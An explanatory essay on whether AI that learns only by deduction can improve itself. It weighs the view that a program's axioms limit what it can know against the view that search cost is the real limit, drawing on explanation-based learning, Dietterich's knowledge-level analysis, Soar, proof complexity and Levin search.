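# Deductive closure and search cost as limits on self-improving AI

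## What a set of axioms implies and what it costs to find out

The deductive closure of a set of axioms is everything that follows logically from them, whether or not anyone has derived it. A program that learns only by deduction can reach only conclusions that its starting axioms already imply. In the 1980s this was a standard reservation about explanation-based learning, a method in which a program proves something about one example and keeps the result as a general rule. Critics still raise it against the idea of AI that improves itself without new data. How much the reservation matters depends on search cost, the computing time and memory needed to find a particular consequence.

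The rules of chess determine the value of every position, but working out that value can be very hard. The rules fit on a page, and the game involves no chance or hidden information. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that every position therefore has one of three values: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already shown in 1913 how to define such values without appeal to a "perfect player". In the translation by Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, Zermelo ends by remarking that the value of the starting position is "still open", and that with an exact answer chess would lose its character as a game. Computers have worked out the endings with up to seven pieces, including kings, but nobody knows whether the starting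 position is a win or a draw.

In principle, chess can be solved by listing every line of play to its end and working backward from the results. Shannon estimated that there are about 30 legal moves per position, which gives roughly a thousand continuations for each pair of moves and 10¹²⁰ lines for a game of 40 moves a side. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A table with the right move for every position would need some 10⁴³ entries. Shannon therefore described the three-way result as "of the nature of an existence theorem".

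### What is implied, what is reachable and what someone has found

An axiom is a statement taken as given. An inference rule specifies how to derive a new statement from those already established. In chess, the rules of the game serve as axioms, and two inference rules are enough to work out which positions White can win. If White is to move and at least one move leads to a position won for White, the current position is won for White. If Black is to move, has a legal move, and every legal move leads to a position won for White, the current position is also won for White. Starting from the positions where Black is checkmated and applying these two rules until they yield no new positions produces the complete list of positions White can win.

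Logicians write Cn(A) for the deductive closure of a set of axioms A. One property of it matters for everything that follows:

Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A)

Adding proved theorems to a set of axioms does not enlarge its deductive closure. However many theorems a program proves and stores, it can in principle conclude only what already followed from the original axioms.

The reachable consequences are the part of the closure that a given system can find within given limits on time and memory. They depend on the system as well as the axioms, since a better method or a faster machine can find more consequences from the same axioms. The set of consequences that somebody has found is smaller still. Storing a new theorem adds to this set, and may also add to the reachable set, because the next search can start from the theorem instead of deriving it again.

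The rules of Othello have always implied that perfect play ends in a draw, but this result was found only recently. *Othello is Solved* (2023) announced a weak solution, which consists of the outcome of perfect play from the starting position and a way to achieve it. The game has around 10²⁸ possible positions, far more than checkers, the largest game that computers had previously solved.

A large number of possibilities doesn't always require a long search, either. In Nim, a game in which two players take matches from piles, some losing positions can be identified without any search. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under the other, and every column holds an even number of ones, the player about to move is in a losing position. Shannon gives another example, a version of chess in which a player may pass. White can at least draw this game. If White has a winning first move, White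 plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, so Black has no winning move either. The game has at least as many lines of play as ordinary chess, but once someone has thought of this argument, proving that White can at least draw takes almost no computation.

### Explanation-based learning on one example

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, set out a general procedure for explanation-based learning (EBL) and illustrated it with a program that learns to recognise cups, an example they adapted from earlier work by Patrick Winston and colleagues. The learner starts with a definition by function: a cup is anything that is liftable, stable and an open vessel. It also has a domain theory, the rules and facts about the subject that its designers supply at the start. Here there are three rules:

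- If a thing is light and has a handle, it is liftable.
- If a thing has a flat bottom, it is stable.
- If a thing has a concavity that points upward, it is an open vessel.

The next input is a single training example, an object called OBJ1. It is light, and it has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing concavity. It also has a colour and an owner named Edgar. The last input is what Mitchell and colleagues call the operationality criterion, which requires the learned definition to mention only structural features that a vision system could detect. "Liftable" doesn't qualify because a camera can't detect it directly.

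The program first proves that OBJ1 is a cup. The proof has three branches. OBJ1 is liftable because it is light and has a handle, stable because it has a flat bottom, and an open vessel because it has a concavity. Neither Edgar nor the colour appears in the proof, so the program can drop both as irrelevant.

The program then generalises the proof. It works back from the conclusion, collecting the conditions that each rule requires and putting a variable x wherever the proof does not depend on this particular object. It stores the result as a new rule: if x is light and has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing concavity, then x is a cup.

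That rule was in the closure before the program was given Edgar's cup. Replacing "liftable", "stable" and "open vessel" in the original definition with the conditions that the domain theory gives for them produces the stored rule, word for word, without using OBJ1. Mitchell and colleagues say that in principle the method needs no training examples. In practice, the example guides the search. Without one, a program would have to generate structural definitions for every conceivable kind of cup, and would spend most of its effort on cups that nobody has ever made.

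The program is now faster because it can recognise the next cup by matching a few visible features instead of building a proof. Ellman's survey of such programs, *Explanation-Based Learning* (1987), describes the stored rule as a compiled version of the explanation, which settles a new case in one step. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich calls this kind of gain symbol-level learning. Lecture slides from the University of Minnesota Duluth, also titled *Explanation-Based Learning*, give the strictest version of the reservation, that with a complete problem solver and unlimited time, an EBL program can already recognise every concept it will ever learn. The slides then cover the question of what happens when time is limited.

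Three rules about cups yield very little that is new, but a learned rule can look quite unlike anything in the input even when the theory is small. In another of the 1986 examples, a program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. It uses one example, a box on an end table, to derive the condition that the box's volume multiplied by its density must be less than 5, the default weight of an end table. Nobody had listed that product as a feature to consider. The program derived it by combining a rule about weight with a rule about which of two objects is lighter.

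Mitchell and colleagues accept the criticism that their method yields no truly new knowledge, but call it "somewhat misleading". They point out that a beginner who has just heard the rules of chess knows, in principle, everything about the game, including the best strategy. They also describe three ways a domain theory can fail a learner. It may be inconsistent, as when one rule gives every end table a default weight of 5 and another computes a different weight from the table's volume and density. It may be intractable, like the rules of chess, which suffice to explain why any move is good or bad but which no one would use to explain why moving the king's pawn two squares is a sound opening. Or it may be incomplete, like the economics available for predicting share prices. More computing can help with an intractable theory, because the answer is in the closure, but the closure of an incomplete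 theory lacks the answer, so the learner needs another fact or rule.

### Checking an answer and finding one

EBL programs guarantee their conclusions by proving them. Many later systems guess instead and rely on a verifier, a procedure that checks a proposed answer or proof. The rules of chess, for example, can be used to verify that a position is checkmate. A test suite is a weaker verifier for computer programs, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers. The main example in mathematics is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A user states a theorem in Lean and supplies a proof, and a small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by a permitted rule from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. The check doesn't depend on how the user found the proof, so a correct guess passes.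 Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant.

A verifier can also be used to train a program through reinforcement learning, in which the program makes many attempts at a task and training adjusts it toward whatever earned a reward. Here the reward depends on whether the verifier accepts the attempt. If the program proposes a hundred proofs of a statement and the verifier accepts four, training makes the choices in those four more probable and the choices in the other ninety-six less probable. The program then tries again, on the same problems or on harder ones. Google DeepMind used loops of this kind to build AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from their rules, and AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems with Lean as its checker. Unlike an EBL program, such a program doesn't store proved rules. It learns better search habits, which can still mislead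 it on any given problem, but the verifier catches the errors. If every attempt fails, however, the results are all the same, so training has no basis for favoring some choices over others.

The loop works because checking a proof often takes far less computation than finding one. Suppose that a proof has 80 steps and that each step offers 30 choices. A computer can check the finished proof by examining 80 steps, but finding it by blind trial means searching among 30⁸⁰ sequences, or about 10¹¹⁸. Checking time grows in proportion to the length of the proof, while the number of sequences multiplies by 30 with every added step. A program that picks the right step nine times in ten will, if its errors are independent, complete the proof about once in 4,600 attempts, few enough for a verifier to check easily. Complexity theorists study a general form of this gap as the P versus NP question, which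 asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

A claim can be checked quickly only if the evidence for it is short enough to read. Checkmate is visible on the board. But the natural evidence that White can force a win from the starting position is a complete plan with an answer to every Black defence, and that plan might be too large for any computer to store. The result of a finished game is easy to verify under the rules of chess, but it shows only that a player beat one opponent once. A program that learns from such results learns from evidence weaker than proof.

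There are several views about what limits a program that learns only by working out the consequences of its starting axioms. One is that the axioms themselves are the limit, because the program already held in principle whatever it learns, so it can become faster but never more knowledgeable. Another is that the main limit is the amount of search required, because even a short list of axioms implies far more than any system has found or could soon find. Others hold that novelty must come from outside the system, as new facts, problems, concepts or verifiers, and that a program left alone with its own output will eventually stop improving.

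## The view that deductive learners gain no knowledge

People who hold that the axioms are the limit start from a definition of knowledge under which a program knows the whole deductive closure of its facts and rules. By this definition, deduction alone can't add to what the program knows. The definition came from an attempt to explain how people predict what a system will do without looking inside it, so it isn't a trick to make the learning disappear, though it may look like one.

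### Newell's knowledge level

Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from electronic devices through circuits and logic to programs that manipulate symbols. Each level leaves out detail from the one below, so a programmer can work without thinking about voltages. Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, proposed a further level above the program. This level describes the system as an agent with goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge, and omits how the agent stores or processes that knowledge. One law, the principle of rationality, connects the parts: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

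Newell then used the principle of rationality to define an agent's knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to the agent so that the principle yields its behaviour. If the agent holds a set of logical statements, the observer should attribute to it everything that can be inferred from them.

The definition matches the way programmers talk. Newell observes that when they say a program can't do something because it lacks a piece of knowledge, they mean that "no amount of processing" by the program on its present data would produce the action. His example is a chess program that can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions. A faster computer won't help that program, although it might help one that has the rule but runs out of time. The strongest argument for the definition is that it separates these two kinds of failure.

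Newell also raised the objection that no human can know all the implications of an arbitrary set of axioms. Philosophers had often proposed equating knowledge with deductive closure, and counterexamples had defeated the proposal each time. Newell replied that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It works well for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of numbers, but poorly for predicting what someone will know after a short time with a new set of mathematical axioms. In cases like the second, an observer has to look below the knowledge level at how the agent searches.

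### Dietterich's classification of learning programs

Newell's address did not cover learning. In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Dietterich (1986) asked what happens when an observer describes learning programs in the same way. He began by making the assumption about deductive closure explicit. Under the knowledge closure axiom, an agent that knows a body of facts also knows all their deductive consequences. Suppose a monkey knows that it can push a chair, climb on it and reach some hanging bananas from the top. To predict that the monkey will get the bananas, an observer must assume that it also knows what these steps achieve together, which follows from the axiom.

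The main test case was LEX, a program that learns to solve integration problems in calculus. LEX starts with the standard operations, such as integration by parts and moving a constant outside the integral, and tries them in every sequence, shortest first. Given enough time and memory, this search solves any problem that the operations can solve. After each success, LEX separates the steps that led to the solution from those that didn't, and generalises from them to a heuristic about when to use each operation. One such heuristic might be to use integration by parts to integrate a product of some function of x and a transcendental function of x.

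LEX's heuristics help it reach solutions faster, but they don't let it solve any problem that the original search couldn't have solved in principle. A knowledge-level description leaves out speed, so Dietterich classed LEX's gain as symbol-level learning, like that of the program that learned about cups. He reached the same verdict on its successor, LEX2, although LEX generalises from examples by induction and LEX2 deduces its heuristics by a method like EBL. The verdict therefore depends on whether the whole program ends up knowing something that it couldn't have worked out before, not on the kind of reasoning it uses internally.

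Deductive programs can gain knowledge if somebody gives them new facts. MRS, for example, is a database program that answers questions by logical inference. If a user enters that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, MRS can confirm that Socrates is mortal. It can't answer the same question about Homer until the user adds that Homer is a man. MRS reasons by deduction throughout, but the fact the user added enlarges its deductive closure.

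Other programs gain knowledge by guessing. AQ11, for instance, infers general rules from examples. In Dietterich's illustration, it receives descriptions of three objects: a small red square and a big black circle, which are pretty, and a small black circle, which isn't. It concludes that everything big or red is pretty. This doesn't follow from the examples, because "big or square" fits them equally well, and the two rules classify a small black square differently. AQ11 chooses between such rules by their form, preferring those that are as general as possible and combine the fewest alternatives. Dietterich called this nondeductive knowledge-level learning.

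Dietterich considered a possible defense of deduction, that AQ11 reasons from an unstated premise, and found that it fails in real applications. Suppose AQ11 started with the premise that either everything that is big or red is pretty, or everything that is big or black is pretty. The small black circle rules out the second possibility, so the first follows by logic. But AQ11 also produced rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 diseased plants. By the same reasoning, it must have started with premises about soybeans and about every other subject it was given, which Dietterich called absurd. The defense does work for a program that has a finite list of candidate rules and uses each example to eliminate some of them, but the more interesting programs choose among infinitely many.

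### Guaranteed conclusions and new ones

The classification creates a dilemma for designers of learning programs. A program that only deduces conclusions from its own axioms learns nothing it didn't already know in principle, but if it goes beyond those axioms, they can't guarantee that its conclusions are true. For example, ID3, another program that learns from examples, classifies everything as pretty after being given one pretty object, and must retract that conclusion when given an ugly one. A program that is told facts, as MRS is, doesn't have to guess, but it depends on whoever supplies them.

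Supporters of EBL had presented its guarantee as an advantage over programs that make unjustified leaps. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, a rewritten version of the 1986 paper, Dietterich called this a comparison of apples with oranges. EBL programs can justify their generalisations because they "already know the right answer". A program trying to find out something new doesn't have the answer, so it has nothing to prove its guess from.

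A partial way out is to accept a weaker guarantee. Dietterich, in *Machine Learning*, a survey for the 1990 *Annual Review of Computer Science*, described as "a major breakthrough" a definition by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, under which a program has learned a rule if the rule is probably approximately correct. Suppose that a program chooses from a set H of candidate rules and receives m examples drawn at random. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases has at most a (1 − ε)ᵐ chance of fitting all the examples. The chance that any rule that bad survives is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, where |H| is the number of candidates. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

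m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

With ten yes-or-no features, for example, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules that require each feature to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it. After 140 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that every rule in the set that fits them all is wrong on no more than 10% of new cases. This guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples, in the same proportions, which is a fact about the world that the program can't deduce from the examples.

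### Chess, and where a system ends

Under the closure axiom, a beginner who has heard the rules of chess already knows everything that follows from them. A grandmaster who studies for years therefore learns nothing at the knowledge level and only gets faster. In 1986 Dietterich called this conclusion "very unsatisfying", because grandmasters certainly seem to know more than novices.

The proposed solution treats the grandmaster as two parts. One part holds the rules and could, in principle, search every line of play. The other is a store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions. This store starts small and grows with study, so it learns at the knowledge level. LEX can be divided in the same way, into a problem solver that can already integrate and a set of heuristics that starts empty.

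On this answer, whether a learner gains knowledge depends on where an observer draws the boundary of the system. Dietterich later considered both extremes. If the boundary is narrow enough, all learning adds knowledge, since even a simple memory unit's output depends on what somebody has stored in it. No learning adds knowledge if the boundary encloses a closed universe, because nothing can enter from outside. Anyone who claims that a learner gained nothing therefore needs to specify which system they mean.

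In the 1990 survey, Dietterich returned to chess. He still preferred to define knowledge by deductive closure, but called its implication for chess an "unfortunate consequence". The survey describes an alternative by the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, who separate implicit beliefs from explicit ones. A belief might count as explicit if the program has stored it or can compute it within a fixed time, which is close to counting reachable consequences instead of the whole closure. Under this definition, the grandmaster learns a great deal. But an ordinary compiler, which translates a program into a faster form, would also count as a learner, and the definition would no longer distinguish getting faster from acquiring a new rule from examples.

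### Learning new facts in Soar

The most detailed reply came from the group, including Newell, that built Soar, a program meant to become capable of general intelligence. When Soar cannot select its next step, it sets up a subgoal to resolve the difficulty and stores the result as a new rule, called a chunk. The chunk's conditions are the features of the situation that mattered to the solution, so chunking is a form of EBL. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) reports that a version of Soar for configuring computers needed between 20 and 200 times fewer steps to repeat a task after chunking.

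The group had also adopted a bolder hypothesis, that chunking was sufficient for all learning. If chunking only stores the results of Soar's own reasoning, it is hard to see how Soar could learn a telephone number. Steier and colleagues acknowledge doubts about whether chunking could acquire new facts, and describe experiments in which Soar learned to recognise and recall objects it had not seen before.

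Recall was the harder problem. If Soar simply stored a rule while looking at an object, the rule's conditions would include the object, and the rule would work only when the object was present. Rosenbloom and Aasman explain in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)* that Soar solves this by assembling a copy of the object from elements it already has, such as letters. The assembly doesn't depend on the object being present, so the stored rule doesn't either, and Soar can later retrieve the copy from a cue.

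Their broader point is that a domain theory can contain statements that the program doesn't yet believe. Suppose a program believes that dolphins are fish, and somebody tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. The program can explain this if dolphins are mammals, since mammals are warm-blooded. It could have constructed the same explanation without this example, but would have had little reason to accept it. In the extreme case, a program could generate every possible statement, start out believing none of them, and use examples to decide which to accept. Such a program could use EBL to learn anything.

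The method also worked for induction from several examples. Soar received a large wheeled square and a large tracked ellipse as good objects, and a large stationary rectangle as a bad one. It already had a hierarchy that classed wheeled and tracked things as mobile. After the three examples, it had narrowed the definition to mobile things of any shape but had not yet determined whether they had to be large.

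These results refute the idea that a program built on EBL can never acquire knowledge, but not the closure axiom, because the new knowledge depended on examples from outside. Dietterich accepted that chunking could store new facts that Soar received as input, but maintained that chunking alone only speeds up computations that would have happened anyway. Dietterich's own example of knowledge gained with the help of EBL was LEAP, which learns circuit design by watching an expert. LEAP can already derive every legal design, but after watching the expert it prefers the steps the expert used, on the assumption that they are good as well as legal. This preference is an inductive guess, because LEAP's proofs establish only that the steps are legal.

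### From no new knowledge to no improvement

Dietterich's classification doesn't imply that a deductive learner left alone can't improve itself. He comes closest to that claim in the 1986 paper when he writes that without external inputs a deductive system "has no source of novelty", where novelty means knowledge outside the deductive closure. The claim would follow only if a gain in knowledge were the only kind of improvement, and Dietterich rejects that premise by defining symbol-level learning as an improvement in computational performance.

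In the 1986 paper, Dietterich allowed that an isolated program could keep gaining beliefs. He imagined one that generates random sentences and believes any that are consistent with what it already believes. It needs no input, and its stock of beliefs keeps growing, though nothing makes the new beliefs true. In the rewritten version, he adopted a stricter rule that a program without input can't learn at the knowledge level, and he counted a source of randomness as an input.

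Dietterich thought the prospects for a theory of symbol-level learning were excellent, and sketched one. A program can solve many problems by generating candidates and testing each, and it improves when part of the test moves into the generator. To sort a list of numbers, the crudest program generates every possible ordering and checks whether the numbers ascend. A better one puts the smallest number first and rearranges only the rest. Applying the same change at every position gives selection sort, a standard method. The crudest program and selection sort are the same at the knowledge level, but ten different numbers have 3,628,800 possible orderings, and selection sort puts them in order with 45 comparisons.

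## The view that search cost is the real limit

People who regard search cost as the real limit think gains like selection sort's matter more than the boundary of the deductive closure. They think a program can keep improving for a very long time just by getting better at finding consequences.

Turing (1950) gave an early version of this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in reply to an objection going back to Ada Lovelace that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the fallacy of assuming that a mind which has a fact immediately has all its consequences too. He granted that this assumption is often useful, but argued that people who forget it is false come to believe that there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences".

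Turing added that machines often surprised him, because he had guessed what they would do instead of calculating it carefully. This is weaker evidence, and he expected critics to credit any surprise to the person who feels it. The point about consequences does not depend on anyone being surprised.

### Knowing the axioms without knowing the theorems

Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Dietterich's knowledge closure axiom assumes this of learning programs, and many formal theories of knowledge assume it of people. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) points out that this assumption has the absurd result that anyone who knows Peano's axioms, the standard axioms for whole-number arithmetic, knows every theorem that follows from them.

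The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called a related puzzle the "scandal of deduction". On a common account of information, a statement is more informative the more possibilities it rules out. The conclusion of a valid deduction rules out nothing that the premises don't, so it adds no information, however long it took to find.

Hintikka's solution was to distinguish surface information from depth information. Some of the descriptions of the world that a language allows at a given level of detail are obviously contradictory. Others contain a contradiction that appears only when somebody works them out in more detail. A measure of surface information excludes only the obviously contradictory descriptions, while a measure of depth information excludes all the contradictory ones. Deduction can therefore increase surface information by exposing hidden contradictions, but it can't increase depth information,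 which already excludes them.

The theory has two weaknesses. No general procedure can find every hidden contradiction, and *A quantitative approach to semantic informativity* (2014) criticises the resulting measure as undecidable and impractical. The theory also gives no credit for deductions in propositional logic, which deals only with combining whole statements using words such as "and", "or" and "not", even though these deductions can be very hard. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) proposed grading them by their use of "virtual information", meaning temporary assumptions like those in an argument by cases. The more deeply a method may nest these assumptions, the more computing it can require. Epiplexity, a more recent measure, similarly allows for limited computing power when estimating what an observer can learn from data.

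Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, dealt with the problem by restricting beliefs instead of measuring information. In their logic of awareness, an agent believes a statement explicitly only if it believes the statement implicitly and is also aware of it:

explicit belief = implicit belief + awareness

The logic leaves the modeller to decide which statements the agent is aware of, so it describes a limit on reasoning without explaining where the limit comes from.

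Computational complexity can supply part of the explanation. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions reasonably quickly. He applies this to an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, perhaps by noticing that it equals 40² − 3². Few could quickly give the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers have the same content. On Aaronson's account, people know a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring. A fast factoring method for very large numbers may not exist.

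### How a guide or a lemma shortens a search

Suppose a program is looking for a 20-step proof and has 30 choices at each step. A learned guide might narrow these to three plausible ones. Or someone might supply a lemma, an intermediate statement that splits the proof into two ten-step halves. The program can then search for each half separately, so the total number of possible sequences is the sum of the numbers for each half rather than their product.

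| Search | Sequences to try | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 30²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁹ | 11 trillion years |
| Lemma at the halfway point | 2 × 30¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | two weeks |
| Guide that leaves three choices | 3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁹ | 3.5 seconds |
| Guide and lemma | 2 × 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁵ | about 0.0001 seconds |

The closure is the same in every row. The guide adds no axioms, and the lemma already followed from them.

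The example assumes a single proof of known length. Real theorems can have many proofs, and the number of choices varies from step to step. The example also assumes that the guide never discards the correct step. If the three choices it keeps include the correct step 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the guide keeps all 20 correct steps only 36% of the time. The table also leaves out the compute needed to train the guide.

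Most importantly, someone has to find the lemma. A program could reach up to 30¹⁰ statements in ten steps. If it treated each as a possible lemma and tried all 30¹⁰ continuations from each, it would be back to searching 30²⁰ sequences. A lemma saves work only if the program, or whoever supplies the lemma, can pick it from a much smaller set of candidates.

A guide doesn't have to discard any choices. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, describe a method that ranks partial solutions by the number of steps so far, d, divided by the probability π that the guide assigns to the whole sequence. It tries the lowest values first, and reaches a solution after visiting at most

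1 + d/π

partial solutions. If the guide gives the correct step a probability of 0.9 every time, the program finds the 20-step proof within about 166 visits. If the guide gives one of the correct steps a probability of only 0.01, the limit rises to about 15,000, but the program still finds the proof.

Orseau and colleagues also calculated how much unreliable clues can speed up a search. In their example, a program makes 100 choices between two options, and only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences is a solution. Halfway down the tree of choices, 1,000 points carry a clue, but only one of them leads to the solution. A program can find all the clues and then search below each one, which takes at worst about 1001 × 2⁵¹ visits to points in the tree. Most of those visits are spent on the 999 misleading clues, but the program still does hundreds of billions of times less work than one that ignores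 clues. Orseau and colleagues suggest that a promising lemma could serve as a clue in theorem proving.

Rerooting Levin tree search divides its time among searches that start from different points, but it needs a way to decide how much time to give each one. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to provide this in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*. Their programs handled complex problems that had defeated earlier methods based on generating explicit subgoals. The results show that a program can learn where to divide a search, but the tests were planning problems with a single agent and no element of chance, so they don't show that the approach would find good mathematical lemmas.

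### When the shortest proof is too long

A perfect guide would pick the correct step every time, but the program would still have to write out every step, which is impossible in practice for some theorems.

Searching for a proof is hard partly because nobody can tell in advance how long to search. In first-order logic, the standard logic of statements about "all" and "some" objects, no program can calculate from a theorem's length a maximum length for its shortest proof. If one could, a program could decide whether any given statement was provable by trying every proof up to that maximum. Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement.

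The length of the shortest proof also depends on which methods the proof can use. Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. In the 1930s the German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that, in standard systems of logic, a mechanical procedure can turn any proof with cuts into one without them. Lemmas therefore add nothing to the closure. The procedure copies the proof of each lemma into every place where the original proof used it. If each lemma in a chain uses the previous one twice, the proof of the first lemma appears more than a billion times after 30 links. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov later showed that, in the worst case, the size of the proof without lemmas grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) in the size of the original.

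*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how much lemmas reduce the size of existing Lean proofs. Some proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contain hundreds of nested intermediate claims, and removing them would make these proofs between 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁵⁰ times larger. But such proofs are rare. Mathlib's proofs use 74% of their intermediate claims exactly once. A claim used once may make a proof easier to follow, but it doesn't shorten it. In a sample of proofs written by OpenAI's systems, 40% were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. A program therefore gains little from adding lemmas unless it reuses them.

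Aryal's sizes come from rewriting particular proofs, so a cleverer proof without lemmas might be much shorter. *Don't Eliminate Cut*, a 1984 paper by the logician George Boolos, gives an inference that can be proved in a few pages with lemmas, but any proof without them, however clever, would be too long for anyone to write down.

Boolos's better-known example, from *A Curious Inference* (1987), uses a function f that grows extremely fast. Its definition takes three short equations:

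f(n, 1) = 2

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

These make f(1, x) equal to 2x and f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ, while f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. The other two premises are that the number 1 has a property D and that whenever a number has D, so does the next number. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

The conclusion plainly follows, because D passes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and eventually to every whole number. But a direct first-order proof has to take those steps one at a time. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) reports Boolos's estimate that any such proof in a standard system needs at least f(4, 4) symbols, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

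A proof in second-order logic, which also allows statements about all sets or properties of objects, takes less than a page. It defines a set as inductive if it contains 1 and also contains the number after each of its members. It defines N as the set of everything that belongs to every inductive set, and proves that applying f to members of N always gives a member of N. Since 5 belongs to N, so does f(5, 5). The things that have D form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has D. This conclusion is in the first-order closure of the premises, but a program limited to first-order proofs could never reach it in practice.

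Gödel had announced a general result of this kind in 1936. He compared systems of arithmetic, each of which can refer to sets one level higher than the one before. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, infinitely many statements have a shortest proof in the lower system that is longer than g(l), where l is the length of the statement's shortest proof in the higher system.

Gödel's higher systems also prove statements that the lower ones can't, so this result alone doesn't establish that search cost matters more than axioms. Ketland mentions a cleaner case, a system called ACA₀, which adds sets of numbers to Peano's axioms. It proves no statement of ordinary arithmetic that those axioms don't already imply, but some of its proofs are vastly shorter. The same thing happens with ordinary reasoning. If 100 people live in 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Ketland estimates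 that a first-order proof of this, stated without numbers or sets, would probably need more than 100 million symbols.

### Definitions that add no theorems

A definition gives a name to something that the existing vocabulary can already express. Logicians call such definitions eliminable because anyone can replace the name in a proof with what it stands for. A definition therefore never makes it possible to prove a new theorem in the old vocabulary, but it can make a proof far shorter. For example, writing a million takes seven digits in decimal notation but a million marks in strokes.

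The saving multiplies when definitions build on one another. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, calculated how long the entries in mathlib would become if every reference to a definition or lemma were expanded down to Lean's basic terms. The longest would have about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. Entries can be up to about 300 layers deep, and each layer roughly doubles the expanded length. As written, the entries have a median length of roughly 50 to 120 tokens at most depths. One seven-token abbreviation expands to 10⁴⁸ terms. These figures count repeated material every time, so they exaggerate how much distinct reasoning the library contains, but they still show that people couldn't have written mathlib in Lean's basic terms.

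Boolos's inference provides a direct test of how definitions affect a search. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best automatic provers for higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic, couldn't find a proof by themselves. Several found a short proof after being given two definitions. One definition stated what it means for a set to be inductive, and the other named the claim that f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set. One of the successful provers, E, also discovered and proved three key lemmas as part of its proof.

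The definitions added nothing to the closure, but the provers succeeded only with them. This is good evidence for the search-cost view. It is also some evidence that novelty has to come from outside, because people had chosen the definitions. Benzmüller and colleagues thought that full automation was within reach, but that provers would first need a controlled way to introduce such definitions themselves.

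Programs can already find some lemmas by working backward from a finished proof. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) presents a method that takes a proof without lemmas and computes lemmas that shorten it, in some cases exponentially. The method needs the complete proof first, so it can't help with a proof like Boolos's, which is too long to write down.

### An optimal search method that nobody can use

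If search cost is the limit, the best possible search method might overcome it. The computer scientist Leonid Levin described such a method in 1973. It works on any problem where a verifier can check proposed answers. It runs every possible program in parallel, gives each program of length ℓ bits a share of the computing time proportional to 2^(−ℓ), and checks every answer the programs produce.

Suppose that some program of length ℓ would find the answer, and the verifier would check it, in a total of t steps. Levin's method then finds an answer within about

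2^ℓ × t

steps. The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. In that sense the method is optimal, because no other program can beat it by more than a constant factor. If there is a fast general way to find short proofs, Levin's method is already fast in the theoretical sense that its running time grows only moderately with the length of the proof.

The constant makes Levin's method useless in practice. For a program of 1,000 bits, about the length of a 125-character sentence, the constant is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. A good theorem prover is many thousands of times longer. The method spends nearly all of its time on programs that do nothing useful, because it allocates time to them only by their length.

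Learning can reduce this waste by giving more time to whatever has worked before. Orseau and colleagues describe a search method, named after Levin, that divides its effort according to probabilities from a guide instead of program length. A good guide can reduce the factor of 10³⁰¹ to a small one. However, a program is not guaranteed to find a good guide, and a guide that works for one kind of problem may be useless for another.

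### Whether speed is only a difference of degree

People who think the axioms are the limit can accept all of these results but reply that they concern only speed. If two programs have the same axioms, the slower one will eventually prove whatever the faster one proves. On this view, a faster program is more convenient but not more capable in any deep sense.

This is reasonable for modest gains. A larger computer could have matched the speedup that Soar gained from chunking. Aaronson agrees that whether a calculation takes 10 seconds or 20 has no philosophical importance. But he argues that the gaps complexity theorists study are so large that they amount to differences in kind. His example is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

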